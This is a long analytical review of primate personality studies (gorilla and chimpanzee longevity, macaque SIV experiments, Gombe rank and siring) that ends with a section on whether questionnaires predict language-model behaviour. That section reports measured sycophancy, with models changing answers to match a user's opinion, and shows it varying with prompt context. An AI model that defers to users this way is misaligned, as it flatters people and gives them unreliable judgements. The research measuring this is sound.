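A time ratio of 1.3 is close to the figure in the press. *Extrovert gorillas live longer* (Nature World News, 2012), citing the Daily Mail, reports a difference of more than 30% and 119 deaths. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the two groups were in extraversion. Comparing the most outgoing tenth with the least outgoing tenth gives a much bigger number than comparing gorillas one standard deviation apart.

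The number of deaths is more informative. By the formula above, 119 gorilla deaths give an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of about 0.77 per standard deviation, compared with 0.57 for the orang-utans. A significant result for the gorillas therefore depends less on luck and is likely to be less exaggerated. But the researchers tested four traits. If none of them was related to survival, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

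The results for dominance, neuroticism and agreeableness are weak evidence against a link with survival. *Potential applications of personality assessments to the management of non-human primates* lists all three as zeros in its table of findings, but a study with 119 deaths would detect a hazard ratio of 0.87 for one of these traits only about one time in three.

### What 18 years of follow-up adds

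Hidden illness should mostly cause deaths soon after the rating, so it is a weaker explanation for the gorillas than for the orang-utans. Over the gorillas' 18-year follow-up, a larger share of the deaths came from animals that were healthy when rated.

However, the early deaths still count towards the overall result. Suppose the 119 deaths were spread evenly, so that about 26 fell in the first four years. Suppose also that hidden illness produced a hazard ratio of 0.4 among those 26, and that extraversion was unrelated to the other 93. The overall ratio would be roughly 0.82, just low enough to be statistically significant. So illness alone could in principle produce the finding, but only if it had a very strong effect on the early deaths.

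Dropping the early deaths would be a useful check, and the remaining 93 deaths would still give an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of about 0.75. Reporting separate hazard ratios for the early and late years would be even better, since a ratio that stays below 1 after a decade is hard to attribute to illness at the start.

Four years may be too short a cut-off because of heart disease, which can develop over many years. It is the main cause of death in captive gorillas, according to the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund's *Outgoing Gorillas Live Longer, Says New Study* (2012). A gorilla in the early stages might become a little less active and playful long before anyone diagnoses the disease.

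Tara Stoinski, one of the researchers, said that they could only speculate about how extraversion might lengthen life. It might strengthen the immune response, as sociability seems to do in rhesus macaques under stress, help gorillas form social ties that protect them from stress, or reduce heart disease. Outgoing gorillas may also come to the front of their enclosures more often, where keepers can see that something is wrong with them. A gorilla housed with incompatible companions may also seem unsociable because of them, and adjusting for rearing and moves would only partly correct for this.

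The researchers also suggested that the link between extraversion and long life may go back to the common ancestor of gorillas and humans. One gorilla study and a weak human relation that varies by region are little evidence for this, particularly as Altschul and colleagues found no such link in captive chimpanzees, which are more closely related to us than gorillas are.

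## Captive chimpanzees: six traits tested against lifespan

The gorilla study suggested that outgoing apes live longer, and keepers had rated many more chimpanzees than gorillas by questionnaire. In 2018, Altschul and colleagues reported on 538 of these chimpanzees. They found that agreeable males lived longer, but found no sign that extraverted chimpanzees did. The estimated benefit of agreeableness is large, but it is the best of twelve results, and the researchers finalised their predictions after analysing the data.

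### The animals and their deaths

Keepers and researchers rated 556 chimpanzees between 1993 and 2010. The team removed 18 because veterinary staff withheld the mortality data or because someone had rated the animal after its death. Removing the second group was clearly right, since a rater who knows that an ape has died may remember it differently. Of the rest, 175 lived in American zoos, 164 at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in the United States, 156 in Japan, and 43 in Australia, the Netherlands and Edinburgh.

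Follow-up lasted between 7 and 24 years, and 187 of the chimpanzees died, compared with 119 of the gorillas and 25 of the orang-utans.

Because captive chimpanzees have shelter, food and medical care, far fewer die in infancy than in the wild, and deaths are concentrated in old age. Altschul and colleagues regard these conditions as a strength of the study because they remove deaths from predators and other outside causes, which might hide a link between temperament and lifespan. But under these conditions the study also can't detect whether a trait helps chimpanzees avoid predators or find food.

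### Six predictions and twelve estimates

The predictions come from life-history theory, which holds that animals trade off early and frequent reproduction against maintaining their bodies. Bold, aggressive animals should tend to breed more and die sooner, while sociable and cautious ones should live longer. Altschul and colleagues therefore expected five of the six traits to go with longer life. They included neuroticism, even though neurotic people tend to die slightly younger, because they reasoned that a fearful chimpanzee is the opposite of a bold one.

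The table gives the hazard ratio for each extra standard deviation of a trait, with its 95% confidence interval. There were 216 males and 322 females.

| Trait | Predicted life | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | longer | 0.66 (0.49 to 0.89) | 1.12 (0.83 to 1.50) |
| Extraversion | longer | 1.04 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.67) |
| Openness | longer | 1.09 (0.76 to 1.55) | 0.77 (0.59 to 0.99) |
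| Conscientiousness | longer | 1.11 (0.78 to 1.58) | 1.01 (0.76 to 1.34) |
| Neuroticism | longer | 0.91 (0.66 to 1.25) | 0.93 (0.73 to 1.17) |
| Dominance | shorter | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.29) | 1.04 (0.83 to 1.30) |

Only the agreeableness prediction held up, and only in males. A male one standard deviation above average in agreeableness had about a third less risk of death than an average male of the same age. Openness also looked protective in females until the researchers adjusted the scores for age.

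The published introduction presents all six as hypotheses to test, but the journal, eLife, also printed its reviewers' comments on the original manuscript. The reviewers called the hypotheses "post hoc in nature" and thought the team had run analyses on a large sample and then explained whatever they found. They also outlined what life-history theory would predict, including that dominant animals would live shorter lives and agreeable animals longer ones. In reply, Altschul and colleagues rewrote the introduction around that theory and referred to their "revised hypotheses". The theory is older than the study, and most of the predictions failed, so the team didn't tailor them all to the results. But the agreeableness prediction can't be counted as one the researchers recorded before they saw the results.

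### The survival tree and the averaged models

Altschul and colleagues first used a survival tree, which divides the animals into groups that differ in survival. Starting with the whole sample, it tests each candidate variable (sex, whether the animal was born in the wild, and the six traits) and selects the one most strongly related to survival. It then splits the animals at the best point on that variable and repeats the process within each group until no variable passes the significance test. A tree can therefore show that a trait is related to survival in only one sex, even if the researchers didn't specify that interaction in advance.

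The tree split the males at an agreeableness score 0.063 standard deviations below the mean (p < 0.027), and males below that score died sooner. It did not split the females on any trait.

The team then checked the tree with hazard models, which produced the figures in the table. These models have to assume some shape for the way risk rises with age, and several shapes are plausible. Instead of choosing one, the researchers fitted many models and averaged the results, giving more weight to models with a better Akaike information criterion, or AIC. It is

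AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of quantities the model estimates and L is how probable the model makes the data. A lower AIC is better, so a model pays a penalty for each extra quantity. A model whose AIC is Δ above the best gets a weight proportional to exp(−Δ/2).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models have AICs of 100, 102 and 106, which give them weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If their log hazard ratios for agreeableness are −0.45, −0.35 and −0.20, the weighted average is about −0.42, which is a hazard ratio of 0.66. The real models also included a frailty term, a separate multiplier on risk for each group of chimpanzees, so that a site with high mortality wouldn't distort the estimates for the traits.

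Averaging protects against a lucky choice of model. The agreement between the tree and the hazard models is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because both use the same deaths.

### How age can pass for openness

Young chimpanzees score much higher on openness than old ones, so the effect of youth on survival could be mistaken for a benefit of openness. The same mistake is possible with extraversion in the gorillas.

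Altschul and colleagues compared animals at the same age, which removes part of this problem, but the scores still depend on how old each animal was when keepers rated it. For example, two females might have the same temperament, but one was born in 1955 and rated at 38, while the other was born in 1975 and rated at 20. The second would get a higher openness score because she was younger when rated. If veterinary care improved between 1995, when the first turned 40, and 2015, when the second did, the second would also have a lower risk of death at 40. Openness would then appear to lower the risk of death, even though the difference came from better medicine.

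To deal with this, the researchers fitted a smooth curve of openness against age at rating and replaced each score with its distance above or below the curve. If the typical score is +0.8 at age 15 and −0.6 at age 40, a 15-year-old who scores +0.5 gets an adjusted score of −0.3, and a 40-year-old who scores −0.1 gets +0.5. The older chimpanzee is more open for her age than the younger one, even though her raw score is lower.

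With adjusted scores, the hazard ratio for openness in females went from 0.77 to 0.82, with an interval of 0.66 to 1.02. Openness had been significant in the original manuscript, which used a less flexible correction based on date of birth. It lost significance only when the team adopted the smooth curves the reviewers had suggested. Altschul and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether openness protects females or is only a proxy for age. The University of Edinburgh's *Affable apes apt to live longer, study shows* still reported "some evidence" for openness, without mentioning age.

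I think the adjustment matters less than it first appears. The estimate shrank by about a quarter on the log scale, so age at rating doesn't account for most of the association. The unadjusted interval already reached 0.99, so almost any change to the analysis could have made it include 1.

Agreeableness correlates much less with age (−0.08 in the original manuscript). Adjusting for age moved its hazard ratio in males slightly further from 1, to 0.61 (0.42 to 0.89), so age is a poor explanation for that result.

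### Allowing for twelve tests

With twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, compared with 19% in the gorilla study. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0042 for twelve tests and 0.0083 for six.

The confidence interval for agreeableness in males implies a p-value. On the log scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so

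standard error = (ln 0.89 − ln 0.49) / 3.92 = 0.152

z = ln 0.66 / 0.152 = −2.73

A z of −2.73 corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.006. The same steps give about 0.010 for the age-adjusted scores. Altschul and colleagues do not report these p-values, which were calculated from the published intervals.

| Agreeableness in males | Implied p | Passes for six tests (0.0083)? | Passes for twelve (0.0042)? |
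|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted scores | 0.006 | yes | no |
| Age-adjusted scores | 0.010 | no | no |

The researchers estimated each trait separately in males and females, rather than once in all the chimpanzees, and the finding exists only in males, so correcting for twelve tests is fairer than correcting for six. The number of traits is also partly a choice. *Characterizing the personality and gray matter volume of chimpanzees that exhibit autism-related socio-communicative phenotypes* uses ratings from the 43-item version of the questionnaire, which Latzman and colleagues had reduced to five traits. Testing five traits in two sexes would put the significance threshold at 0.005, which the result for agreeableness would also miss.

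However, trees of this type usually correct for the number of variables they test at each split. If Altschul and colleagues kept that setting, their p-value of 0.027 already accounts for testing all the traits in males, but not for searching among the females too. The Bonferroni correction is also somewhat too strict when the traits overlap. If no trait were related to survival, a result this strong would still appear somewhere among twelve independent tests about 7% of the time, or 11% for the adjusted scores. I think the result is suggestive, but I wouldn't treat it as established.

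The finding's restriction to males is another weakness, because the prediction was about chimpanzees in general. Roughly pooling the two published estimates gives a hazard ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.70 to 1.06). *Chimpanzee personality and its relations with cognition and health*, a thesis on the same 538 animals, nevertheless reports that agreeable chimpanzees lived longer, apparently without needing to separate the sexes. Whether the association holds across both sexes therefore seems to depend on the statistical model.

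Altschul and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference. In the wild, males who join coalitions to attack others are more likely to sire offspring, so agreeable males may mate less often but over more years. However, the analysis includes no measure of reproduction. The reviewers also pointed out that the results might reflect what helps an ape survive in captivity.

The thesis partly tests whether agreeable chimpanzees live longer because they suffer less stress. If so, agreeableness should be associated with lower stress as measured in their blood. Among chimpanzees at Yerkes, however, a stress measure combining several blood markers was associated with dominance rather than agreeableness, although it was associated with agreeableness in two samples of people.

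### Why extraversion, and why only in gorillas?

The gorilla and chimpanzee studies both used ratings of captive apes, and extraversion falls with age in both species. Altschul and colleagues suggest that the remaining explanation for the different results is the mating system. In gorilla groups, one or two males have exclusive access to several females, whereas chimpanzees of both sexes mate with many partners.

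They don't explain how this would make sociability protect one species and not the other, and other primates don't fit the idea well. According to studies they cite, sociable baboons and sociable female rhesus macaques also live longer, and in both species females mate with several males.

These findings may instead be unstable. Suppose extraversion had a hazard ratio of 0.85 in both species. With 119 deaths, the gorilla study would detect it a little over 40% of the time. The chimpanzee study, judging by the width of its intervals, would miss it in both sexes about three times in four. Roughly one time in three, we would therefore see a link in gorillas and none in chimpanzees, even though the species did not differ. Pooling the age-adjusted chimpanzee estimates for the two sexes gives an interval from 0.75 to 1.38, which is compatible with a substantial benefit, so the university's statement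 that extraversion "had no impact" on chimpanzee longevity is too strong.

An earlier analysis makes instability more plausible. Altschul, King and colleagues (2016), in *Longevity and personality in captive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, examined almost 600 rated chimpanzees and reported a strong negative coefficient for extraversion (p < 0.0001) and weaker positive ones for agreeableness and dominance. In the usual form of that model, a negative coefficient would mean that extraverts died sooner, yet the abstract discusses extraversion as important for health in both gorillas and chimpanzees. The analysis published two years later again found an effect of agreeableness, but not of extraversion or dominance. Most of the animals were presumably the same, so the change probably came from the statistical model rather than from chance, and differences in mating system can't explain it.

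Extraversion in the gorillas included play and curiosity, but in chimpanzees curiosity belongs mainly to openness. The link between extraversion and lifespan in gorillas and the doubtful link between openness and lifespan in female chimpanzees could therefore involve some of the same behaviour.

If the mating-system explanation is right, keepers detected real traits in both species, and those traits have different consequences in each. If the findings are unstable, the ratings may still be accurate, but the survival data support them much less, particularly the claim that any one named trait matters. I think instability is more likely, mainly because of the 2016 result.

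No replication in other captive chimpanzees or independent reanalysis appears to have been published. *Potential applications of personality assessments to the management of non-human primates* lists agreeableness as a positive predictor of chimpanzee lifespan, but its table omits that this was found only in males. Altschul (2019) made the data public in *Data from: Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees*, so anyone could test whether the result holds when early deaths are removed.

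New deaths would provide a better test. At the last count, in 2016 and 2017, 336 of the chimpanzees were still alive. Researchers could update the records and test a single prediction, that agreeable males live longer, which would need no correction for multiple tests. If the hazard ratio is 0.66, about 45 more male deaths would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it is closer to 0.8, they would need about 160.

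## Rhesus macaques and wild chimpanzees: health, rank and offspring as outcomes

Captive apes differ in the infections they catch and the veterinary care they receive, and a lifespan study can adjust for these differences only if someone recorded them. John Capitanio and other researchers in California avoided part of this problem by rating the temperament of male rhesus macaques and later giving them the same virus or vaccine. Their experiments were small, and the best-known result did not reappear in a simple form when they tried to replicate it.

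The study of wild male chimpanzees at Gombe has a different weakness. Its outcomes, rank and offspring, are important in a chimpanzee's life, but most came before the ratings, and the raters had spent years watching the males compete.

### The same virus for every macaque

Capitanio (1999), in *The relationship of personality dimensions in adult male rhesus macaques to progression*, used ratings of adult males on 25 adjectives, made while the animals lived in their birth groups. About a year and a half later, the researchers infected 18 of them with simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), which causes a disease like AIDS in macaques. In males with higher Sociability scores, virus levels in the blood fell, the stress hormone cortisol dropped faster, and antibodies against a second virus rose.

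To see why the shared infection matters, consider what determines how often an animal is ill:

illnesses per year = exposures per year × chance of illness per exposure

If a sociable ape meets twice as many infected companions as a solitary one but is half as likely to fall ill each time, the two will fall ill equally often. A zoo study would then find no relation between sociability and illness, even though sociable apes resist infection better. Conversely, if outgoing gorillas happened to live in cleaner enclosures, they would live longer without being more resistant. When researchers inject every animal with the same dose on a known date, exposure is equal, so any difference beyond chance must come from how the animals respond.

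Equal exposure to the virus doesn't make sociability random. A male who grew up among many relatives might be both more sociable and better fed, and the better food, rather than his sociability, might help him control the virus.

The study also had only 18 animals, so a correlation had to reach about 0.47 to be significant. The researchers had four traits and at least five kinds of repeated measurement, so they could have examined 20 or more relations, enough for one to be significant by chance.

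### A second SIV experiment

Capitanio, Abel and colleagues (2008), in *Personality and serotonin transporter genotype interact with social context to affect immunity*, describe the 1999 analysis as exploratory. They designed their own experiment around Sociability from the start. Two observers rated 88 males, and the Sociability score combined the ratings for "affiliative", "warm" and "solitary" (reversed). The researchers then picked 36 males who scored at least half a standard deviation above or below the average. Comparing extremes makes a relation easier to detect, but it produces larger correlations than the full group would show.

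The team left out males with a history of health problems, which makes it less likely that a low score reflected an existing illness. Nearly two years after moving the animals indoors, the team injected 24 males with the same dose of SIV. The other 12 got saline and served as companions.

Half of the infected males met the same two companions at every session, and the rest met a changing set of one to three others. The study included the changing groups because an earlier experiment, reported in *Social stress results in altered glucocorticoid regulation and shorter survival* (Capitanio, Mendoza and colleagues, 1998), had linked unstable social groups to earlier death from SIV.

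The main outcome was the viral set-point, the level at which the amount of virus settles some weeks after infection. Set-point predicts survival well, and in this experiment its week 10 value correlated −0.73 with the number of days a male lived, which ranged from 56 to 713. Vets followed written criteria for when to put a sick animal down, and they knew neither the hypotheses nor the group assignments. A keeper's opinion of a male was therefore unlikely to affect his recorded survival.

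Sociability had no significant direct relation to the set-point (p > 0.15). This result fails to support the 1999 study but does not refute it, because with 24 animals there was an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.55 or larger.

In the unstable groups, less sociable males showed more sustained submission in the first two weeks (r = −0.76, 12 males) and higher activity in a set of genes that respond to viral infection (r = −0.75, 10 males). Neither relation was significant in the stable groups. Capitanio and colleagues propose that temperament affects how a male copes with unfamiliar monkeys, which affects his immune response, which in turn affects the virus.

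The evidence linking these steps is incomplete. Sociability was related to gene activity at week 2, but a higher set-point was related to gene activity at week 6, when the researchers report no relation between gene activity and Sociability. Gene activity at the two times correlated 0.77, so an indirect effect is plausible. The estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.76 runs from about −0.93 to −0.33.

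The claim of equal exposure also has a gap. Every male received the same virus, but the researchers grouped sociable males only with each other, and did the same with unsociable males. An unsociable male's poor response might come from his own temperament or from that of his companions. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the result would be the same in mixed groups.

### Vaccines and colds

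Vaccines let researchers compare immune responses without making the animals ill. In *Personality influences tetanus-specific antibody response in adult male rhesus macaques*, Maninger, Capitanio and colleagues (2003) gave males a tetanus booster after moving them from their birth groups to individual cages. High-Sociable and Low-Sociable males had similar antibody levels on the day of the injection, but the High-Sociable males responded more strongly over the following months. Had the starting levels differed, the sociable males might simply have kept more protection from earlier vaccinations. Antibody response is a reasonable sign of how well part of the immune system works, though a stronger response is not the same as better health.

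In *Social temperament and lymph node innervation*, Sloan, Capitanio and colleagues (2008) looked for a mechanism by examining lymph nodes from seven of the uninfected companions in the second SIV experiment. Nerve fibres that release a stress-related transmitter were 2.8 times as dense in the less sociable males. The reported p-value is below 0.0001, but it comes from an analysis of 4,574 small patches of tissue. Across the seven animals, the correlation between Sociability and nerve density was −0.64 (p = 0.12). Dropping one outlying animal strengthened it to −0.85 (p = 0.03), so the conclusion depends heavily on whether that animal is included.

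*Sociability and susceptibility to the common cold* (2003) used the same design in people. Researchers had 334 volunteers answer questionnaires about their sociability, then exposed them to a cold virus. Sloan and colleagues cite it as evidence that less sociable people are more vulnerable to such infections. The study had over ten times as many participants as either SIV experiment, which makes a link between sociability and resistance more believable, though the participants rated themselves.

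### Injuries and illnesses in veterinary records

The macaque evidence is weaker without a controlled infection. In *Rhesus macaque personality, dominance, behavior, and health*, Robinson, Coleman and colleagues (2018) counted injuries and illnesses in the veterinary records of 85 macaques at two American research centres. Forty-five had been injured at least once, and 32 had been ill, most often with diarrhoea.

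Macaques rated as more confident or more anxious had fewer injuries for their age. Adding personality, observed behaviour, sex and rank to the statistical model improved its fit for injuries (p < 0.02) but not for illnesses. These results are only a weak test of whether sociable macaques are healthier, because the friendliness score came from one reversed item, "depressed", which one centre relabelled "socially withdrawn".

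Other studies also found no link with illness. *Potential applications of personality assessments to the management of non-human primates* lists four traits that were unrelated to the incidence of diarrhoea in laboratory rhesus macaques. Sociability was unrelated to the number or length of illnesses in zoo snub-nosed monkeys. However, three of the four macaque traits were related to the risk of chronic diarrhoea in animals that staff had moved between enclosures. This fits the idea from the second SIV experiment that temperament matters mainly under social stress, but it could also be a chance result of testing many combinations.

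The injury result is also hard to interpret because Robinson and colleagues counted injuries from birth to the end of the study, so most of them probably happened before anyone rated the animals. Losing many fights may make a macaque fearful, which lowers its confidence score. Robinson completed her ratings before reading the medical histories, but the other raters included the technicians who looked after the macaques every day and would have seen many of the wounds.

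### Rank among the males of Gombe

At Gombe, Weiss and colleagues measured rank from pant-grunts, calls that a subordinate chimpanzee gives to a dominant one. They used 6,153 calls between males, recorded from 1978 to 2015, and scored them the way chess ratings score games. The caller lost points and the receiver gained them, with larger changes when the result was unexpected. They then converted the points into a daily score between 0 and 1 for each male, roughly his chance of winning against a typical rival.

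Thirty-four males were old enough to include, and 28 of them had ratings from 2010. Among the 19 whose rank was known up to at least age 26, each extra standard deviation of Dominance went with a peak rank score 0.099 higher (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.190), or about one place in the hierarchy.

Nearly half of this effect depends on one animal, Pax, who suffered severe testicular injuries when young and stayed at the edge of the group, with low rank, throughout his life. Without him, the estimate falls to 0.052 (interval −0.030 to 0.134). His injuries could have both kept his rank low and made him seem timid to raters, whatever his temperament would otherwise have been.

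A second model used every daily score of the 28 males, nearly 150,000 in all, and allowed the relation to change with age. Higher Dominance went with higher rank (p < 0.001), with no clear sign that this held only early or late in life. The large number of scores adds little confidence in the result, since they all come from the same 28 animals.

The evidence for Conscientiousness is much weaker. At Gombe, this trait means being predictable and neither impulsive nor reckless. Weiss and colleagues say that less conscientious males ranked higher and call the effect significant, but the p-value for the main effect in their table is 0.658. Conscientiousness and Dominance also correlated −0.60 across the 46 rated males, so a low Conscientiousness score may partly reflect high Dominance.

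### Dominance and offspring

The researchers identified fathers from DNA in faeces. For each of 55 sirings up to 2014, involving 22 rated males and 24 mothers, they compared the father with the other males who could have sired the infant. There were typically about 11 candidates.

The best model included the male's age, his rank at the time and his relatedness to the mother. Dominance still mattered after these adjustments. If x is a male's Dominance score in standard deviations, the model gives an otherwise average male

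odds of siring = 0.07 × 2.59^x × 0.72^(x²)

The last term makes the benefit level off. Converting the odds to probabilities gives the following.

| Dominance score | Chance of siring a given infant |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9% |
| 0 | 6.5% |
| +1 | 11.5% |
| +2 | 11.2% |

By comparison, one standard deviation of rank multiplied the odds by 1.44 (interval 1.05 to 1.97), which would take an average male from 6.5% to 9.2%. The Dominance effect looks larger, at 2.59, but its interval runs from 1.30 to 5.16. The best model is only about six times as well supported as one without personality traits, based on the model weights introduced in the previous section.

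The model comparison doesn't support the further claim in the study's abstract that lower Conscientiousness went with more offspring, independently of rank. Adding Conscientiousness slightly worsened the AIC of both the basic model and a model that already included Dominance.

### Criterion contamination

The 2010 raters had known the males for an average of nearly 16 years, and some for as long as 29. If a male held the top rank for eight years, a field assistant who watched him throughout will probably rate him high on "dominant" and "decisive". Researchers who compare that rating with his rank will find a strong relation, but possibly only because the assistant remembered the rank.

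Psychologists call this *criterion contamination*, meaning that a rater's knowledge of the outcome, or of its early signs, affects the score. It differs from reverse causation because the outcome only has to change the rater's opinion, not the animal. Lifespan studies largely avoid the problem as long as raters score living animals, as in the captive chimpanzee study.

Weiss and colleagues reply that dominance rank and the trait Dominance are different things, measured with different data. None of the items is about pant-grunts or the chance of winning a fight, and the raters drew on a wide range of situations. Weiss and colleagues are right that the two measures aren't the same by definition, since someone could rate a low-ranking male as bold or a high-ranking one as anxious.

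Their reply doesn't show that the raters ignored rank, though. The Dominance score at Gombe combines only three items, "dominant", "decisive" and "dependent" (reversed), and it would be very difficult to judge how dominant a chimpanzee is while setting aside years of seeing others submit to him. The raters' broad experience doesn't solve this problem, because it included seeing the male's successes.

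In a study of Japanese macaques, *Comparison of personality domains derived from personality ratings and behavioral observations*, raters gave higher-ranking animals higher scores for both dominance and friendliness, but the ratings weren't associated with observed behaviour. High-ranking macaques may be friendlier in ways the observations missed, or raters may think well of animals they know to be successful.

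The siring result is less open to bias, because field assistants can't see which mating leads to a conception and the analysis adjusts for rank. But the assistants could see who mated, and some of the paternity results had been published by 2010.

Adjusting for rank may also fail to remove all of its influence. A daily rank score measures a male's competitive standing imperfectly, and a rater's memory of his whole career may add information. Suppose true standing correlates 0.4 with siring, 0.8 with the daily rank score and 0.6 with the rating, and that nothing else connects these three measures. After adjustment for the rank score, the rating will still correlate about 0.10 with siring. Rated dominance would then appear to predict offspring independently of rank, even if raters had recorded only their memory of rank.

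Researchers have also linked sociability to longer life in baboons and rhesus macaques by recording behaviour such as grooming instead of asking for ratings. This avoids the influence of a rater's overall impression, but these studies don't test whether a keeper's or field assistant's rating would also have predicted longer life.

At Gombe, the most direct remedy is to test the 2010 ratings only against later rank changes and sirings, adjusting for each male's rank up to 2010. If the 55 sirings were spread evenly, only about eight came after the ratings, far too few for a useful test. At the same rate, there would have been about 30 sirings between the ratings and 2026, though some of the rated males will have died. Rank would give a better test, because it can be recorded for every surviving male each year. If males with high Dominance scores rose further after 2010 than others who held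 the same rank that year, the raters' memory of past rank could not easily explain the difference.

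## Language models: do trait questionnaires predict behaviour in a separate session?

Researchers can give a language model a personality questionnaire in one conversation and a behavioural test in another, so that the model has no record of its earlier answers. So far, scores on broad traits such as agreeableness have had little consistent relation to behaviour in such tests. Answers to questions about one specific behaviour predict it better when the test takes place in the same conversation, but in a comparison of 11 models, only two still showed a clearly positive relation when the test took place in a new conversation.

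Even a strong result would be evidence only of concurrent validity, or at best of prediction over a very short gap. The model doesn't change between the two sessions, and the criterion in these studies is another test, not something that happened when people used the model.

### What counts as an individual, and as later

An ape rated at 20 and followed to 38 has aged, changed companions and perhaps fallen ill. A language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Testing the model again a month later is therefore most like rating an ape in the morning and watching it in the afternoon. A new version has different weights, but it may differ so much from the old one that it is more like a relative than the same animal at a later age.

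It is also less obvious who the individuals are. A correlation needs many cases, and researchers can get them in several ways.

| What differs between the cases | What a correlation would mean |
|---|---|
| The model | Models with higher scores show more of the behaviour |
| The version of one model | When the score changes between releases, so does the behaviour |
| The persona, a character description in the prompt | Descriptions that raise the score also change the behaviour |
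| The sampling settings, such as how much randomness goes into choosing words | Small fluctuations in the answers go with fluctuations in behaviour |

The ape studies compared different animals, so comparing different models is the nearest equivalent. Most of the results below instead compare runs of the same model, which can give a different correlation. Suppose model A averages 4.5 for agreeableness and gives in to users on 60% of questions, while model B averages 3.5 and gives in on 30%. The more agreeable model gives in more often, but A may give in no more often in runs where it scores 4.6 than in runs where it scores 4.4. Someone choosing between A and B needs the correlation across models.

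Correlations across models are hard to establish because there are few models to compare. For n cases, the usual test calculates

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 (a t of 2.26) to be significant at the 5% level. Running each model a thousand times barely helps, since that only makes each of the 11 data points more precise. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.30 would take about 85 models. These would also have to be reasonably independent, but many models share a developer or were trained on much the same text.

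Within one model, 54 runs bring the threshold down to about 0.27, but only if the runs are independent of one another.

### Broad traits and set tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation. They then tested the models for risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy (changing an answer to match the user's opinion). About 24% of the relations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists have found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

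If the runs were independent, chance alone would make only 5% of the relations significant, so the scores may not be pure noise. But a relation can't help predict anything about a new model if the direction of the relation is unpredictable. The largest models did somewhat better, though only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, matching the human direction 82% of the time.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. The models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently across three versions of the instruction. If the questionnaire measured a tendency that affects behaviour, sycophancy should have changed too. But agreeableness may have little to do with this kind of sycophancy, which the researchers measured with moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer.

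### Asking about one specific behaviour

Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked whether the earlier failure came from the models or from the questionnaire. They compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, in which attitudes, perceived expectations and a sense of control shape a person's intention, which leads to behaviour. People's intentions correlate at about 0.47 with their later behaviour.

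The items are very specific. Before a card game, for example, a model rates from 1 to 7 how far it intends to follow a loss-averse strategy over the next 20 rounds. A Big Five item covers only a general trait, such as being talkative.

Each model answered these questions about two policies per task. For sycophancy, the policies were independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain. Three temperatures (which control randomness), three random seeds and three system prompts gave 27 combinations for each policy, or 54 observations per model and task. The behaviour score measured how closely the model's behaviour matched the policy in the questions. No prompt included an instruction to act on the answers.

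The table shows the average correlation within models when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, and when they were in separate ones.

| Task | What the model did | Same session | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Answered 30 factual questions and rated its confidence twice | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Judged 52 moral dilemmas, then judged them again after the user suggested the opposite answer | 0.47 | −0.07 |
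| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over in each round | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For the first three tasks, the same-session average was 0.40, close to the human figure. That average covers two sets of questions per task, while the table shows only the better set. For sycophancy, the researchers' theory had singled out questions about outside expectations, but the figure for those questions was only 0.19.

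Models also differed widely. In the same session, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same developer, averaged −0.53. In separate sessions, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and LLaMA 3.3 70B (0.66) had a clearly positive relation. Qwen3 235B, the most human-like model in the 2025 study, fell from 0.72 in the same session to −0.14 in separate sessions. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

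### How the questionnaire changes the behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the collapse for sycophancy to context priming. A language model generates each response from the whole conversation so far, so a questionnaire earlier in the same conversation can affect its later behaviour.

The raw rates of sycophancy support this. The models gave in to the user on 0% of the dilemmas after questions about independent judgement, 43% after questions about deferring, and 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation. Their self-reports were fairly similar in the two kinds of session (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02).

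Even a questionnaire that doesn't mention the behaviour can have this effect. After the Big Five items, the models gave in on only 17% of the dilemmas and turned over 13.2 cards per round in the card game instead of 8.9, but their implicit bias hardly changed.

Here the measurement influences the outcome, unlike in criterion contamination. A tester who runs a questionnaire and a sycophancy test in one conversation could therefore record far less sycophancy than users will encounter. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for any test meant to predict behaviour in deployment.

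Priming doesn't fully explain the relation between questionnaire answers and behaviour. For LLaMA 3.3 70B, the relation was stronger in separate sessions (0.66) than in the same session (0.38). If the model's answers mattered only because they were in the conversation, removing them should have weakened the relation.

### Two policies, two clusters

The 54 observations per model contain much less information than 54 independent observations would. In a plot of self-reports against behaviour, the points for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias form two clusters, one for each policy. The correlation mostly reflects the gap between these clusters, which the researchers measured 27 times under slightly different settings. Treating the runs as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The same problem arose when the thousands of tissue patches from seven macaques were treated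 as independent.

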